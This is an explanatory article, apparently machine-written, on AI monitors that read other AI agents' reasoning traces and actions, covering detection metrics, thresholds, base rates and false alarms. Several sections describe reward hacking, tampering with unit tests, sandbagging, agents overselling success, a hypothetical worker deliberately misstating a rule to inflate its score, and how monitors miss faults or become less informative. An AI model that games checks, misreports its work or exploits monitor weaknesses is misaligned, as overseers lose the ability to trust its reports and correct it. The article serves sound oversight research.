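# AI monitors that read another AI's reasoning to find its errors, and the false alarms they raise

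## What a monitoring AI reads and what it decides

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads what another AI, the worker, wrote and did during a task and judges whether something went wrong. The record is everything the monitor gets to read about the task, and a flag is a verdict that the record contains a fault. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, now regards this arrangement as typical. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one frontier AI agent reading another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. Such monitors run during training and testing as well as after release. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, lists AI companies, outside organisations and governments among their users.

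Take a company that lets an AI handle expense claims. An employee comes back from a trip and claims £35 for lunch and £38 for dinner, both on the same Tuesday. Company policy allows £40 per person per day for meals. The worker goes through six steps:

1. It reads the two receipts.
2. It checks that the date falls within the trip.
3. It classes both items as meals.
4. It looks up the policy and writes down that the limit is £40 per meal.
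5. It compares £35 and £38 with £40 and finds both under the limit.
6. It pays £73.

The correct payment was £40. Steps 5 and 6 follow correctly from step 4, and the message that reaches the employee ("approved, within policy") looks like any other approval. The monitor receives the record and the policy, and returns a flag or a pass. It may also have to name the step where the fault first occurs, which is harder. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight AI monitors read solutions to physics problems, and scored detecting a fault separately from locating it. A monitor that flagged a faulty solution but named the wrong step got credit only for the flag.

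### From critics to monitors

Monitors that read another AI's reasoning grew out of attempts to help people judge AI output. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models on critiques that people had written, mostly of short summaries. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and its critique was that the setting was a video game. People who were given the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. OpenAI later trained a critic for code, CriticGPT, along similar lines. When Saunders and colleagues asked for a critique, the model had to produce one even if the answer was perfect. Whether the answer had any flaw was a separate yes-or-no question, which they could use to decide whether to ask for a critique. A monitor has to answer that question correctly to avoid false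 alarms.

Those critics read answers. A monitor can also read the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which a reasoning model writes at length before it answers. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, UK AISI and other organisations, proposed that developers run automated systems over these traces to flag suspicious or harmful behaviour. The developer could then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further. They presented monitoring as one more layer of safety, imperfect like the others. They also considered it fragile, because changes in how companies train models could make the traces less informative. They asked developers to measure how well monitoring works on each new model and to publish the results.

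UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) argues for monitoring AI agents, which now browse the internet, run code, work with other agents and speed up AI research. The more access an agent has, the more harm it can do by acting wrongly or exceeding its instructions. A monitor that detects a problem in time can trigger an automatic safeguard or call in a person. The primer lists plain mistakes among the things to detect, alongside unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, so its argument doesn't depend on AI systems having bad intentions. It also states that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

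In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from UK AISI's testing that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) makes a similar forecast from two indirect measures, which OpenAI calls imperfect: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how much it can control what it writes.

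### What the monitor gets to read

Sometimes the monitor sees only actions and outputs. In the expense case, it sees that the worker opened two receipts, looked up the policy and paid £73. None of this explains how the worker reached that amount, so the monitor has to apply the policy itself to find the error. Even then, it can tell only that its amount differs from the worker's, not where the worker went wrong.

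A raw reasoning trace would show it the misreading. The trace, too, is a by-product of the work, though of an odd sort. Korbak and colleagues explain why it carries information. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, a long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the written text, which acts as working memory. And the training of reasoning models mostly rewards the final answer without grading the trace directly, so a trace can contain things that training would have discouraged in an output. (A model that merely follows a prompt to "think aloud" is different: its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful as anything else it writes.)

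They separate two reasons why a model writes its reasoning down. It may need to on hard tasks, but on easier ones it may only tend to, and that tendency can change. Applying a meal allowance is surely easy for a current model, so step 4 may not appear in the trace, and the worker could misapply the limit without writing about it.

Outsiders often get a summary instead of the reasoning trace. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, reports that OpenAI shows customers of its reasoning models only summaries, while Anthropic offers settings that return the raw text, a summary or neither. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) order what a monitor might read by its distance from the model's computation: internal activations, the raw trace, a processed version of the trace,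 and the explanation that users see. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. A summary may drop the hedging and backtracking that a monitor could have used to gauge the worker's confidence, and a user-facing explanation may be written more for clarity or persuasion than for fidelity.

Li and colleagues did not test those outer steps. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) has some evidence on them from a small sample. The summaries were a fraction of the length of the original reasoning, and one turned a hedged recollection into a definite value. Suppose the expense worker had written "per day or per meal? probably per meal". A summary that kept only "the limit is £40 per meal" would have removed the words that might have led a monitor to check the limit.

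A decision log is the worker's account, written for a reader, of what it decided and why. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes a working example, kept by an agent that manages reminders on a user's phone. On each run, the agent saves the data it examined, the reminders it reviewed, its decision on each and its reasons. A good log also covers what the worker turned down. In *Brain API* (2026), the designers of a system that checks agents' requests against policy posed six questions that an auditor might ask afterwards. A record of the decision and its alternatives was enough to answer all six, while a plain log of one request and one verdict was enough to answer two. The designers chose the questions, so the margin overstates their system's advantage, but nobody can recover a rejected option from a log that omitted it. *The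 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log rejected plans and reasoning traces together with tool calls, inputs and outputs.

A decision log can mislead an auditor because the agent being audited writes it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a constructed case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log holds a confirmation from its chat interface, but the server that issues permissions, whose log is complete for the period, holds no approval. The firm's claim therefore fails on that email, though an auditor who read only the agent's log would have seen no problem. Zhao proposes comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent does not write, such as the mail gateway's list of deliveries or, for an expense claim, the bank's list of payments.

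Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to keep event logs automatically. The duties start in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that the article does not specify which of those logs would prove or disprove a particular claim. Even a complete set of logs would not show the intent behind an approval.

### Mistakes, breaches and misconduct

The misreading at step 4 is an honest mistake, because the worker was applying the policy and got it wrong. It would be a breach of instructions if the company had also told the worker to pass every claim above £50 to a person, and the worker noted the instruction but paid anyway because it judged the claim too trivial to bother anyone with. Writing "per meal" would be deliberate misconduct if the worker's score depended on how many claims it closed in an hour, and it had read the limit correctly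 but wrote those words so the claim would go through without a query. The decision log in that last case could match the honest worker's log word for word.

A monitor has to detect these faults in different ways. It can find the breach by comparing the instruction with the payment. Misconduct is sometimes explicit in the trace. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage", and a monitor can catch a sentence like that without knowing the subject. An honest mistake has no such sentence to catch. The false rule appears in the same tone as the true ones, so the monitor needs to know enough about the subject to recognize that it is false.

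A monitoring AI often misjudges an error even when it can read all of the reasoning that contains it. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models check security analyses of computer code written by three other models. The jury was given the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Human reviewers had judged 34 of the analyses incorrect, and the jury labelled only 4 of those as incorrect. In one case, one of the models being checked claimed that null characters embedded in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for it. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, which is false because the functions that measure the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character.

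A monitor that catches honest mistakes won't necessarily catch misconduct, because an AI that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to get past the monitor. Korbak and colleagues think most of the risk may come from an adversary that is trying to, and suggest tests in which a team of attackers tries to defeat the monitor.

Yeadon and colleagues still used honest errors as a stand-in for misconduct because, they point out, deployed models rarely misbehave on demand, and a flaw that a researcher plants may not resemble the ones models produce. They link honest errors to misconduct through solutions that reach the right answer by a false step. These have something in common with reward hacking, where a model earns a good score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. In both cases, the output looks acceptable but the process behind it is not. The comparison seems fair as far as reading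 goes, since a monitor that checks only the result will pass either record, but it does not extend to concealment.

### Catches, misses and false alarms

Suppose the monitor reads 1,000 expense claims, of which 50 contain a fault. Each verdict has one of four outcomes.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty record (50) | 40 catches | 10 misses |
| Faultless record (950) | 95 false alarms | 855 correct passes |

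The usual measures all come from these four numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all records that are faulty | 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 |
| Recall, or sensitivity | share of faulty records that the monitor flags | 40 / 50 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | share of faultless records that it passes | 855 / 950 = 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | share of faultless records that it flags | 95 / 950 = 0.10 |
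| Precision | share of flags that point to a real fault | 40 / 135 = 0.30 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and specificity | (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85 |
| g-mean² | recall times specificity | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 |

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when faults are rare. This monitor's accuracy is 89.5%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would reach 95%. On balanced accuracy, which Yeadon and colleagues use as their main measure of detection, a monitor that never flagged anything would score 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Its g-mean², the product of recall and specificity, would be 0, as it would for a monitor that flagged everything. G-mean² also penalizes a gap between recall and specificity. A monitor with recall of 1.0 and specificity of 0.5 has the same balanced accuracy as one with both at 0.75, but its g-mean² is 0.50 rather than 0.56.

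What counts as a good enough value on these scales depends on the use. Korbak and colleagues note that a high false-positive rate can be tolerable where having the worker try again costs little. Rerunning 95 sound expense claims costs almost nothing, but having an accountant review them would be expensive.

The g-mean² measure has a more elaborate form for experiments in which researchers slip a cue into the question, such as a hint at a particular answer, and the monitor must tell from the trace whether the cue swayed the worker. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets it out, following Guan and colleagues (2025). Say the worker gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the cue and 60% with it. The cue then accounts for 40 of those 60 points, and a useful monitor should flag at least two thirds of the hinted answers; the remaining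 third would probably have come anyway. The score multiplies success against that target by the geometric mean of two specificities, one from runs without the cue and one from runs where the worker saw the cue and did not follow it:

$$g\text{-mean}^2 = \text{TPR}_{\text{mc}} \times \sqrt{\text{TNR}_{\text{no cue}} \cdot \text{TNR}_{\text{cue not followed}}}$$

Here TPR is recall, TNR is specificity, and "mc" marks the adjusted target. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this measure to compare a new model with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size. The developers use one batch of responses to pick the problems on which the cue has an effect, then compute the score on another batch. Using the same batch for both would favour problems where chance had exaggerated the effect, and the monitor would then appear to miss influence that did not exist.

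Researchers disagree about whether such a score describes the worker or the monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats monitorability as a property of the worker, independent of how capable the monitor is. Li and colleagues treat it as dependent on the monitor, which has to beat a simple baseline on held-out cases. Their view fits the measurements better, since every reported score comes from a particular monitor, and a low score may mean either that the worker's reasoning is opaque or that the monitor is weak.

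The measures so far apply to yes-or-no decisions. Many monitors instead return a score, say from 0 to 1, and someone must choose the cut-off above which the monitor flags a record. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate faulty records from faultless ones at all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty record scores higher than a randomly chosen faultless one. If two faulty records score 0.9 and 0.4, and three faultless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the faulty record scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ordering is 1. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen cut-off, it is convenient for comparing monitors, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor will raise at the cut-off used in practice.

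## How the number of false alarms depends on the threshold and on how rare errors are

Two monitors with the same AUROC can raise very different numbers of false alarms. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) ran AlignmentCheck, a monitoring prompt released by Meta, on two different models to detect agents hijacked by instructions that an attacker had planted in something the agent read. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the two versions had AUROCs of 0.930 and 0.934 and caught 90.0% and 88.3% of hijacked sessions, but one flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and the other 3.8%.

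### From a score to a flag

A monitor's cut-off is also called its threshold. In the AUROC example, the two faulty records scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the three faultless ones scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.7, the monitor catches one fault and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to just below 0.4 catches the other fault but also flags the faultless record at 0.6. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, and unless the monitor ranks every faulty record above every faultless one, a threshold low enough to catch every fault will also raise false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues ran one version of AlignmentCheck at two settings on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic sessions. The looser setting raised recall from 76.9% to 84.7% and the false-positive rate from 17.3% to 22.1%.

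Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar trade-off for a monitor that blocks dangerous commands from the company's coding agent. A fast first pass, instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower second pass re-examined the actions the first had stopped, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. Both miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real actions. Whether the second pass is worth adding depends on how many of the agent's actions are dangerous and how much harm a missed one does.

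### Precision when faults are rare

Suppose a company processes $N$ expense claims, of which a share $\pi$ is faulty. The monitor has recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$. There are $N\pi$ faulty claims, so it makes $N\pi R$ catches. There are $N(1-\pi)$ faultless claims, so it raises $N(1-\pi)F$ false alarms. Precision is the catches divided by all flags, and $N$ cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

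Here are two monitors on 100,000 claims, with the first monitor also tried on a batch where faults are common.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Share faulty | Catches | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5% | 1% | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 1% | 800 | 495 | 62% |
| 98% | 5% | 20% | 19,600 | 4,000 | 83% |

The first and last rows describe the same monitor. Its flags are mostly right in one batch but mostly wrong in the batch where 1% of items are faulty, because there it can raise a false alarm on 99,000 items and catch an error in only 1,000.

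The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that a record is faulty multiplied by $R/F$, the monitor's recall divided by its false-positive rate. If 1% of records are faulty, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so $R/F$ has to exceed 99 before most flags are right. Even a monitor that caught every fault would need a false-positive rate of about 1% or less. Raising recall from 80% to 98% multiplies the odds that a flag is right by only about 1.2, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% multiplies them by ten.

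The first monitor in the table is slightly better than real monitors. In tests by METR (2025) on runs involving reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of these runs at a false-positive rate of 5%. A base rate near 1% is realistic for some serious faults. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined a public collection of real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents overselling their success in 1.8% of them and weakening the checks on their work in 1.9%. Ordinary mistakes on hard tasks can be far more common.

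Security researchers have known about this problem for over two decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits Axelsson with formalizing it for computer intrusion detection as the base-rate fallacy. Tests of agent monitors still tend to obscure it. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found that attacked sessions made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that also included harmless ones. None of the eleven evaluations varied this share. Precision measured on such a test is a poor guide to precision at a company where 2% of sessions are bad, though anyone who has the recall and the false-positive rate can recompute it with the formula. For this reason, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict harmful behaviour, reports precision at a chosen base rate. At a base rate of 2%, the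 two AlignmentCheck versions tested on AgentDojo would have precisions of 9.6% and 32%.

Recomputing precision for a new base rate assumes that the false-positive rate stays the same on new records, but it often changes. The AlignmentCheck version that flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo flagged 31.3% on AgentDrift. At a 2% base rate, that increase lowers its precision from 32% to 5.4%. One reason the rate changes is that some harmless records look much more suspicious than others. A simpler detector in the same study flagged 11.8% of plainly benign sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% base rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were plainly benign and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. For expense claims, a monitor tested on domestic trips might raise several times as many false alarms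 when foreign receipts are included.

### When a low-precision monitor is worth having

A precision of 17% sounds useless, but it may be a bargain if a missed fault is expensive. Let $p$ be the probability that a particular record is faulty, given everything the monitor has read. A flag wastes $C_{\text{false}}$ if the record is sound, which has probability $1-p$. A pass costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ if the record is faulty, which has probability $p$. Flagging is cheaper on average when $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, or

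$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits Elkan with the rule that the threshold should depend on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the monitor should flag any record that is more likely faulty than not. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the monitor should flag any record with a probability of being faulty above 1/201, or about 0.5%. Nearly all the records just above that threshold will be fine, but a person should still review them.

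With those costs, the noisy monitor is better at a 1% base rate. It misses 20 faults, equivalent to 4,000 reviews, and raises 4,950 false alarms, for a total of 8,950 reviews. The quieter monitor misses 200 faults, equivalent to 40,000 reviews, and raises 495 false alarms, for a total of 40,495. The noisy monitor catches 180 more faults and raises 4,455 more false alarms, so it is better as long as a miss costs more than about 25 times as much as a false alarm.

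*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar calculation from experiments with AI overseers. When an overseer was given a detailed trace of how the work was done, rather than no trace, the share of flawed items it missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but its false-positive rate rose from 39% to 60%. In a batch of 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the detailed trace is an improvement only if a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of the items were flawed and the rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be nearly 1,500 times as bad.

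The rule requires a probability, and a monitor's score often isn't one. Even a score that was an accurate probability in testing becomes inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose a monitor's scores were accurate on a test set where half the records were faulty. A score of 0.5 meant that the evidence pointed neither way, so at a company where 1% of claims are faulty, a record with the same score has a 1% chance of being faulty. The practical alternative is to try many thresholds on records whose faults are already known, add up the costs at each threshold, and keep the one with the lowest total. If the share of faulty records in that set isn't realistic, the totals need reweighting. The threshold can also differ from record to record, since an error in a £30,000 invoice costs more than one in a £30 lunch claim.

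### Checking every step

So far each record has had one verdict. Many monitors judge each step as the agent takes it, which lets them stop a bad action in time but gives them many chances to be wrong. If a monitor wrongly flags a sound step with probability $f$, and its mistakes are independent, the probability that a faultless record of $n$ steps gets at least one flag is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If a monitor has a 1% false-positive rate per step and its false alarms are independent, it has about a 39% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 50 correct steps. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per step.

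In practice, a monitor's mistakes aren't independent. A monitor that misunderstands a company's meal policy will probably flag every step that applies it, so its false alarms are concentrated in some records. In the extreme case, where the monitor flags either all 50 steps of a faultless record or none, it flags only 1% of faultless records. Real monitors presumably fall somewhere between this figure and the one for independent mistakes, and only a test on whole records can show where.

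Anthropic's 0.4% false-positive rate was per action. If the errors were independent, 18% of harmless sessions with 50 checked actions would include a wrongly blocked one, as would 55% of those with 200. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and calls this evidence that the monitor is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But a 0.4% false-positive rate would also produce blocks in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 harmless actions and no dangerous ones. Gusto's sessions may have been shorter, and the monitor may have improved since the 0.4% was measured, but the 10% figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

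*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) measured how false alarms build up over the steps of a run. Its monitors estimated, after each step, the chance that an agent would end up with a correct answer. On a set of questions that take several steps to answer, stopping any run whose estimate ever dropped below 0.4, with the aim of keeping false alarms to 40%, stopped 60% of the runs that would have succeeded. Recalibrating the scores so that 0.4 meant a 40% chance of success did not reliably bring false alarms under the target. Calibration matches each score to the success rate of the runs that receive it, but the false-positive rate is the share of successful runs that drop below the threshold at any step.

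One way to limit false alarms is to set the threshold using whole runs. This method takes a sample of runs known to be sound, records the highest suspicion score in each run, and chooses a threshold that few of these scores exceed. It sets the threshold somewhat higher than the sample suggests, because the sample might be unrepresentative by chance. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of sound runs will be flagged, the method needs at least 59 sound runs, and with fewer it never flags anything. It also assumes that future runs resemble those in the sample.

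Applying this to the raw scores kept false alarms at 12% but caught only 36% of the failing runs. Sadhuka and colleagues replaced the raw score with a running comparison of how likely the sequence of scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one. A low score counts for less in this comparison if successful runs often have one at the same point. The comparison caught 78% of failing runs with 31% false alarms, still within the 40% target.

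### Estimating how many records are faulty

A monitor that is too noisy to trust on any single claim can still show how common faults are. Its flags come from two sources, so the share of all records that it flags, $q$, is

$$q = \pi R + (1-\pi)F$$

Solving for the base rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - F}{R - F}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a formula for estimating the true error rate from an AI judge's flag rate and traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The noisy monitor flagged 5,930 of 100,000 claims, or 5.93%. Subtracting the 5% it would flag if no claims were wrong leaves 0.93 percentage points. Dividing that by 0.93, the gap between its recall and its false-positive rate, gives an error rate of 1%. This estimate is correct even though five in six flags were false alarms, because estimating the number of errors doesn't require knowing which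 claims are wrong.

Misses and false alarms also partly cancel out when a monitor's flags are counted to estimate an overall error rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge made 24 errors on individual items, 8 false positives and 16 misses, but its uncorrected estimate of the overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

The formula works only if the analyst knows the false-positive rate accurately. When errors are rare, almost all flags are false alarms, and the estimate is the small remainder after subtracting them. The next table shows how the estimate changes when the true false-positive rate is 5% and the analyst assumes a slightly different rate.

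| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimate when 1% are faulty | Estimate when 20% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.1% | 20.9% |
| 4.5% | 1.5% | 20.4% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 20.0% |
| 5.5% | 0.5% | 19.6% |
| 6% | below zero | 19.1% |

An error of half a percentage point barely matters in the right-hand column, but in the middle column it raises or lowers the estimate by half. Estimating a 5% false-positive rate to within half a point, with 95% confidence, takes about 7,300 records that people have confirmed to be faultless. Few published studies have close to that many. For one dataset, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled examples of the kind needed to estimate specificity, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of review comments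 made the same point, and based its false-positive rate of 3.2% on 3 errors in 94 pairs. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The study included this uncertainty in its final intervals, and it set the estimate to zero whenever the flag rate fell below 3.2%.

The same worry applies to the coding-agent figures of 1.8% and 1.9%, which came from an AI judge. A false-positive rate of 1% would account for about half of each. The researchers had another model argue against every severe verdict to guard against false positives, but figures this small are still very sensitive to any remaining error.

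Low recall also causes trouble. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when $R - F$ is small, because dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a deployed transaction system that recognized only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure, so its near-zero flag rate didn't show that failures were rare. The paper also argues that any flag rate from such an insensitive judge must be a large undercount, whatever its false-positive rate. This can't be true in general, because a judge that wrongly flags 10% of sound records will flag 10% of a batch with no faults.

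Recall and the false-positive rate must also be the same on the new records as on the ones used to measure them. Abbasi and colleagues' results make that doubtful whenever the tools, the tasks or the mix of harmless records has changed. During a busy season for foreign travel, a company that tracks its monthly flag rate could easily mistake extra false alarms for a rise in errors.

### What false alarms cost besides reviews

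A false alarm can delay an action for no benefit. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that an overly suspicious overseer sends sound work back to be redone and takes up the time of the human reviewers it was supposed to relieve. Developers can limit the harm by choosing what happens after a flag. When Anthropic's monitor blocks an action, the coding agent gets the reason and can look for a safer route, so a false alarm usually results in one retry. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and calls in the user.

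False alarms make people stop taking flags seriously, and this effect is the hardest to measure. Hospitals have long had this problem. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians described losing trust in pop-up alerts after too many false ones and then overriding most of them, including the appropriate ones. The interviews suggest that nobody raised the threshold because those in charge of quality and safety feared a missing alert more than a superfluous one, while clinicians had to deal with the superfluous ones. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* counted 48 studies that looked at alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. In some studies, staff had switched the alarms off.

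Similarly, according to *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), reviewers who checked public-health data for anomalies and faced thousands of alerts a day gave up on them and went back to looking through the data by hand. They also couldn't tell whether few alerts meant a calm day or badly set thresholds.

The largest measurement of how well people review AI agents' requests comes from Anthropic, which had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent that asked permission for its commands. The researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. Testers in a mock environment have less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic published the result while arguing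 for its automated monitor to replace such requests. But neither the lower stakes nor Anthropic's interest in the result easily explains the decline within sessions. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of these requests, mostly correctly, since most commands are harmless.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a slower version of the same effect among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Over 11,429 reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which is evidence against a general loosening of standards. The reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more. The submissions hadn't become smaller, but size is a crude measure of how much scrutiny code needs.

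These two studies concern permission requests and routine code review, where nothing has marked the item as suspicious. A monitor's flag is a stronger signal, and people may well stay alert to it for longer, particularly if most flags turn out to be right. Neither study measured how quickly people's attention fades at a precision of 17% compared with 62%.

A fairly small decline in reviewers' attention could change which monitor is better. In the example where a miss costs 200 times as much as a review, the noisy monitor's total cost was 8,950 and the quieter monitor's was 40,495, assuming that reviewers recognize every real fault they are shown. Suppose they still do so with the quieter monitor's 1,295 flags but overlook some of the real faults among the noisy monitor's 5,930. If they overlook more than about 16% of those real faults, the quieter monitor has the lower total cost.

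## What the written reasoning adds to a monitor's view

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more faults but also flags more correct work. With better evidence, a monitor can catch more faults and raise fewer false alarms, and the obvious evidence to add is the worker's reasoning trace.

### Monitors with and without the trace

OpenAI tested AI monitors while training a reasoning model on programming tasks, and published the results in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). In each task, the model had to make an unfinished code repository pass all its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on parts of a program. The model could write the missing code or tamper with the tests. In one run, it wrote in its reasoning that it could define a function that skips every test, then added the function. OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for this kind of cheating, giving one monitor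 only the model's actions, such as code edits and commands, and another both the actions and the reasoning.

The monitor that read the reasoning trace caught many hacks that the other one missed. The reverse was so rare that it barely shows on OpenAI's chart. OpenAI expects the gap to widen as the work gets more complicated, since a bug hidden in 10,000 lines of new code is hard to find by reading the code but easy if the model has written "Let's hack". The chart counts only hacks that at least one monitor caught, so it doesn't show how many both missed, or how often either of them flagged an honest solution.

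In December 2025 OpenAI published a much broader comparison, which it summarised in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, give the details. The suite has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments:

- Intervention tests change one thing about the task, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the worker's answer. The researchers tell the monitor that the worker saw the hint even when it didn't, so that only the worker's record differs between the two cases.
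- Process tests use maths and physics problems that, according to experts, have only a few routes to the answer, each needing particular theorems. When the worker gets the answer right, the monitor has to find one of those routes in the record.
- Outcome tests use tasks where the result reveals what the worker did. If a coding task is impossible and its tests pass anyway, the worker must have subverted the tests.

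The monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort, saw only the reasoning trace, only the actions (such as tool calls) and final answer, or everything. The researchers scored it by g-mean², the product of recall and specificity, on which deciding by coin toss scores 0.25. Monitors that saw only actions and answers had poor to middling scores. Those that saw only the trace did much better, and those that saw everything generally did best.

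Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a partial exception, because its traces were the least useful to the monitor of any model tested, while its actions were relatively informative. But every monitor in the study was an OpenAI model, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that these monitors may read traces from OpenAI models more easily.

The suite provides less evidence about false alarms. On several outcome tests, the monitors had high recall but flagged many runs labeled clean. Some of those flags were arguably right because the worker had attempted sabotage and failed, and the researchers removed some of these cases. They also didn't set the monitors' thresholds using ordinary traffic, which a company would do. They report anecdotally that false alarms haven't been a big obstacle for similar monitors on OpenAI's internal coding agents, which is encouraging but doesn't let a company calculate the precision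 it would get.

Nor does any of these tests ask the monitor to find an honest mistake, as the physics solutions of Yeadon and colleagues do.

### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

When the same model reasoned for longer, the monitor's score tended to rise. Developers can therefore choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length. OpenAI found that the smaller model could roughly match the larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it used more compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax." It trained only one model of each size, and one of them was far from the trend, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

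Monitors also did better when they reasoned more, and the improvement was larger when they could read the trace. This matters if developers want to use a trusted weaker model to watch a stronger, untrusted one.

OpenAI also asked the worker a follow-up question after it had finished, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and gave the monitor the reasoning that the worker wrote before replying. This improved detection, especially when the original trace was short. Giving the monitor only the reply helped less, so the workers evidently revealed things in their reasoning that they left out of their replies. The method is still preliminary, but a company can reserve it for doubtful cases. If a claim looked odd, for example, the company could ask the expense worker how it had read the meal limit.

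Monitors may do worse when the reasoning is shorter. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, Guan and colleagues found that monitors' scores rose early and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through one run. The scores largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. On one test of sandbagging, the score fell because the prompt had almost stopped affecting the model's behaviour, which left mostly noise to measure. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released most of the datasets, with a filter for such cases, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

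These runs did not directly reward or punish the content of the reasoning trace. Training a model against its monitor can make its reasoning less informative.

### When the worker has to write it down

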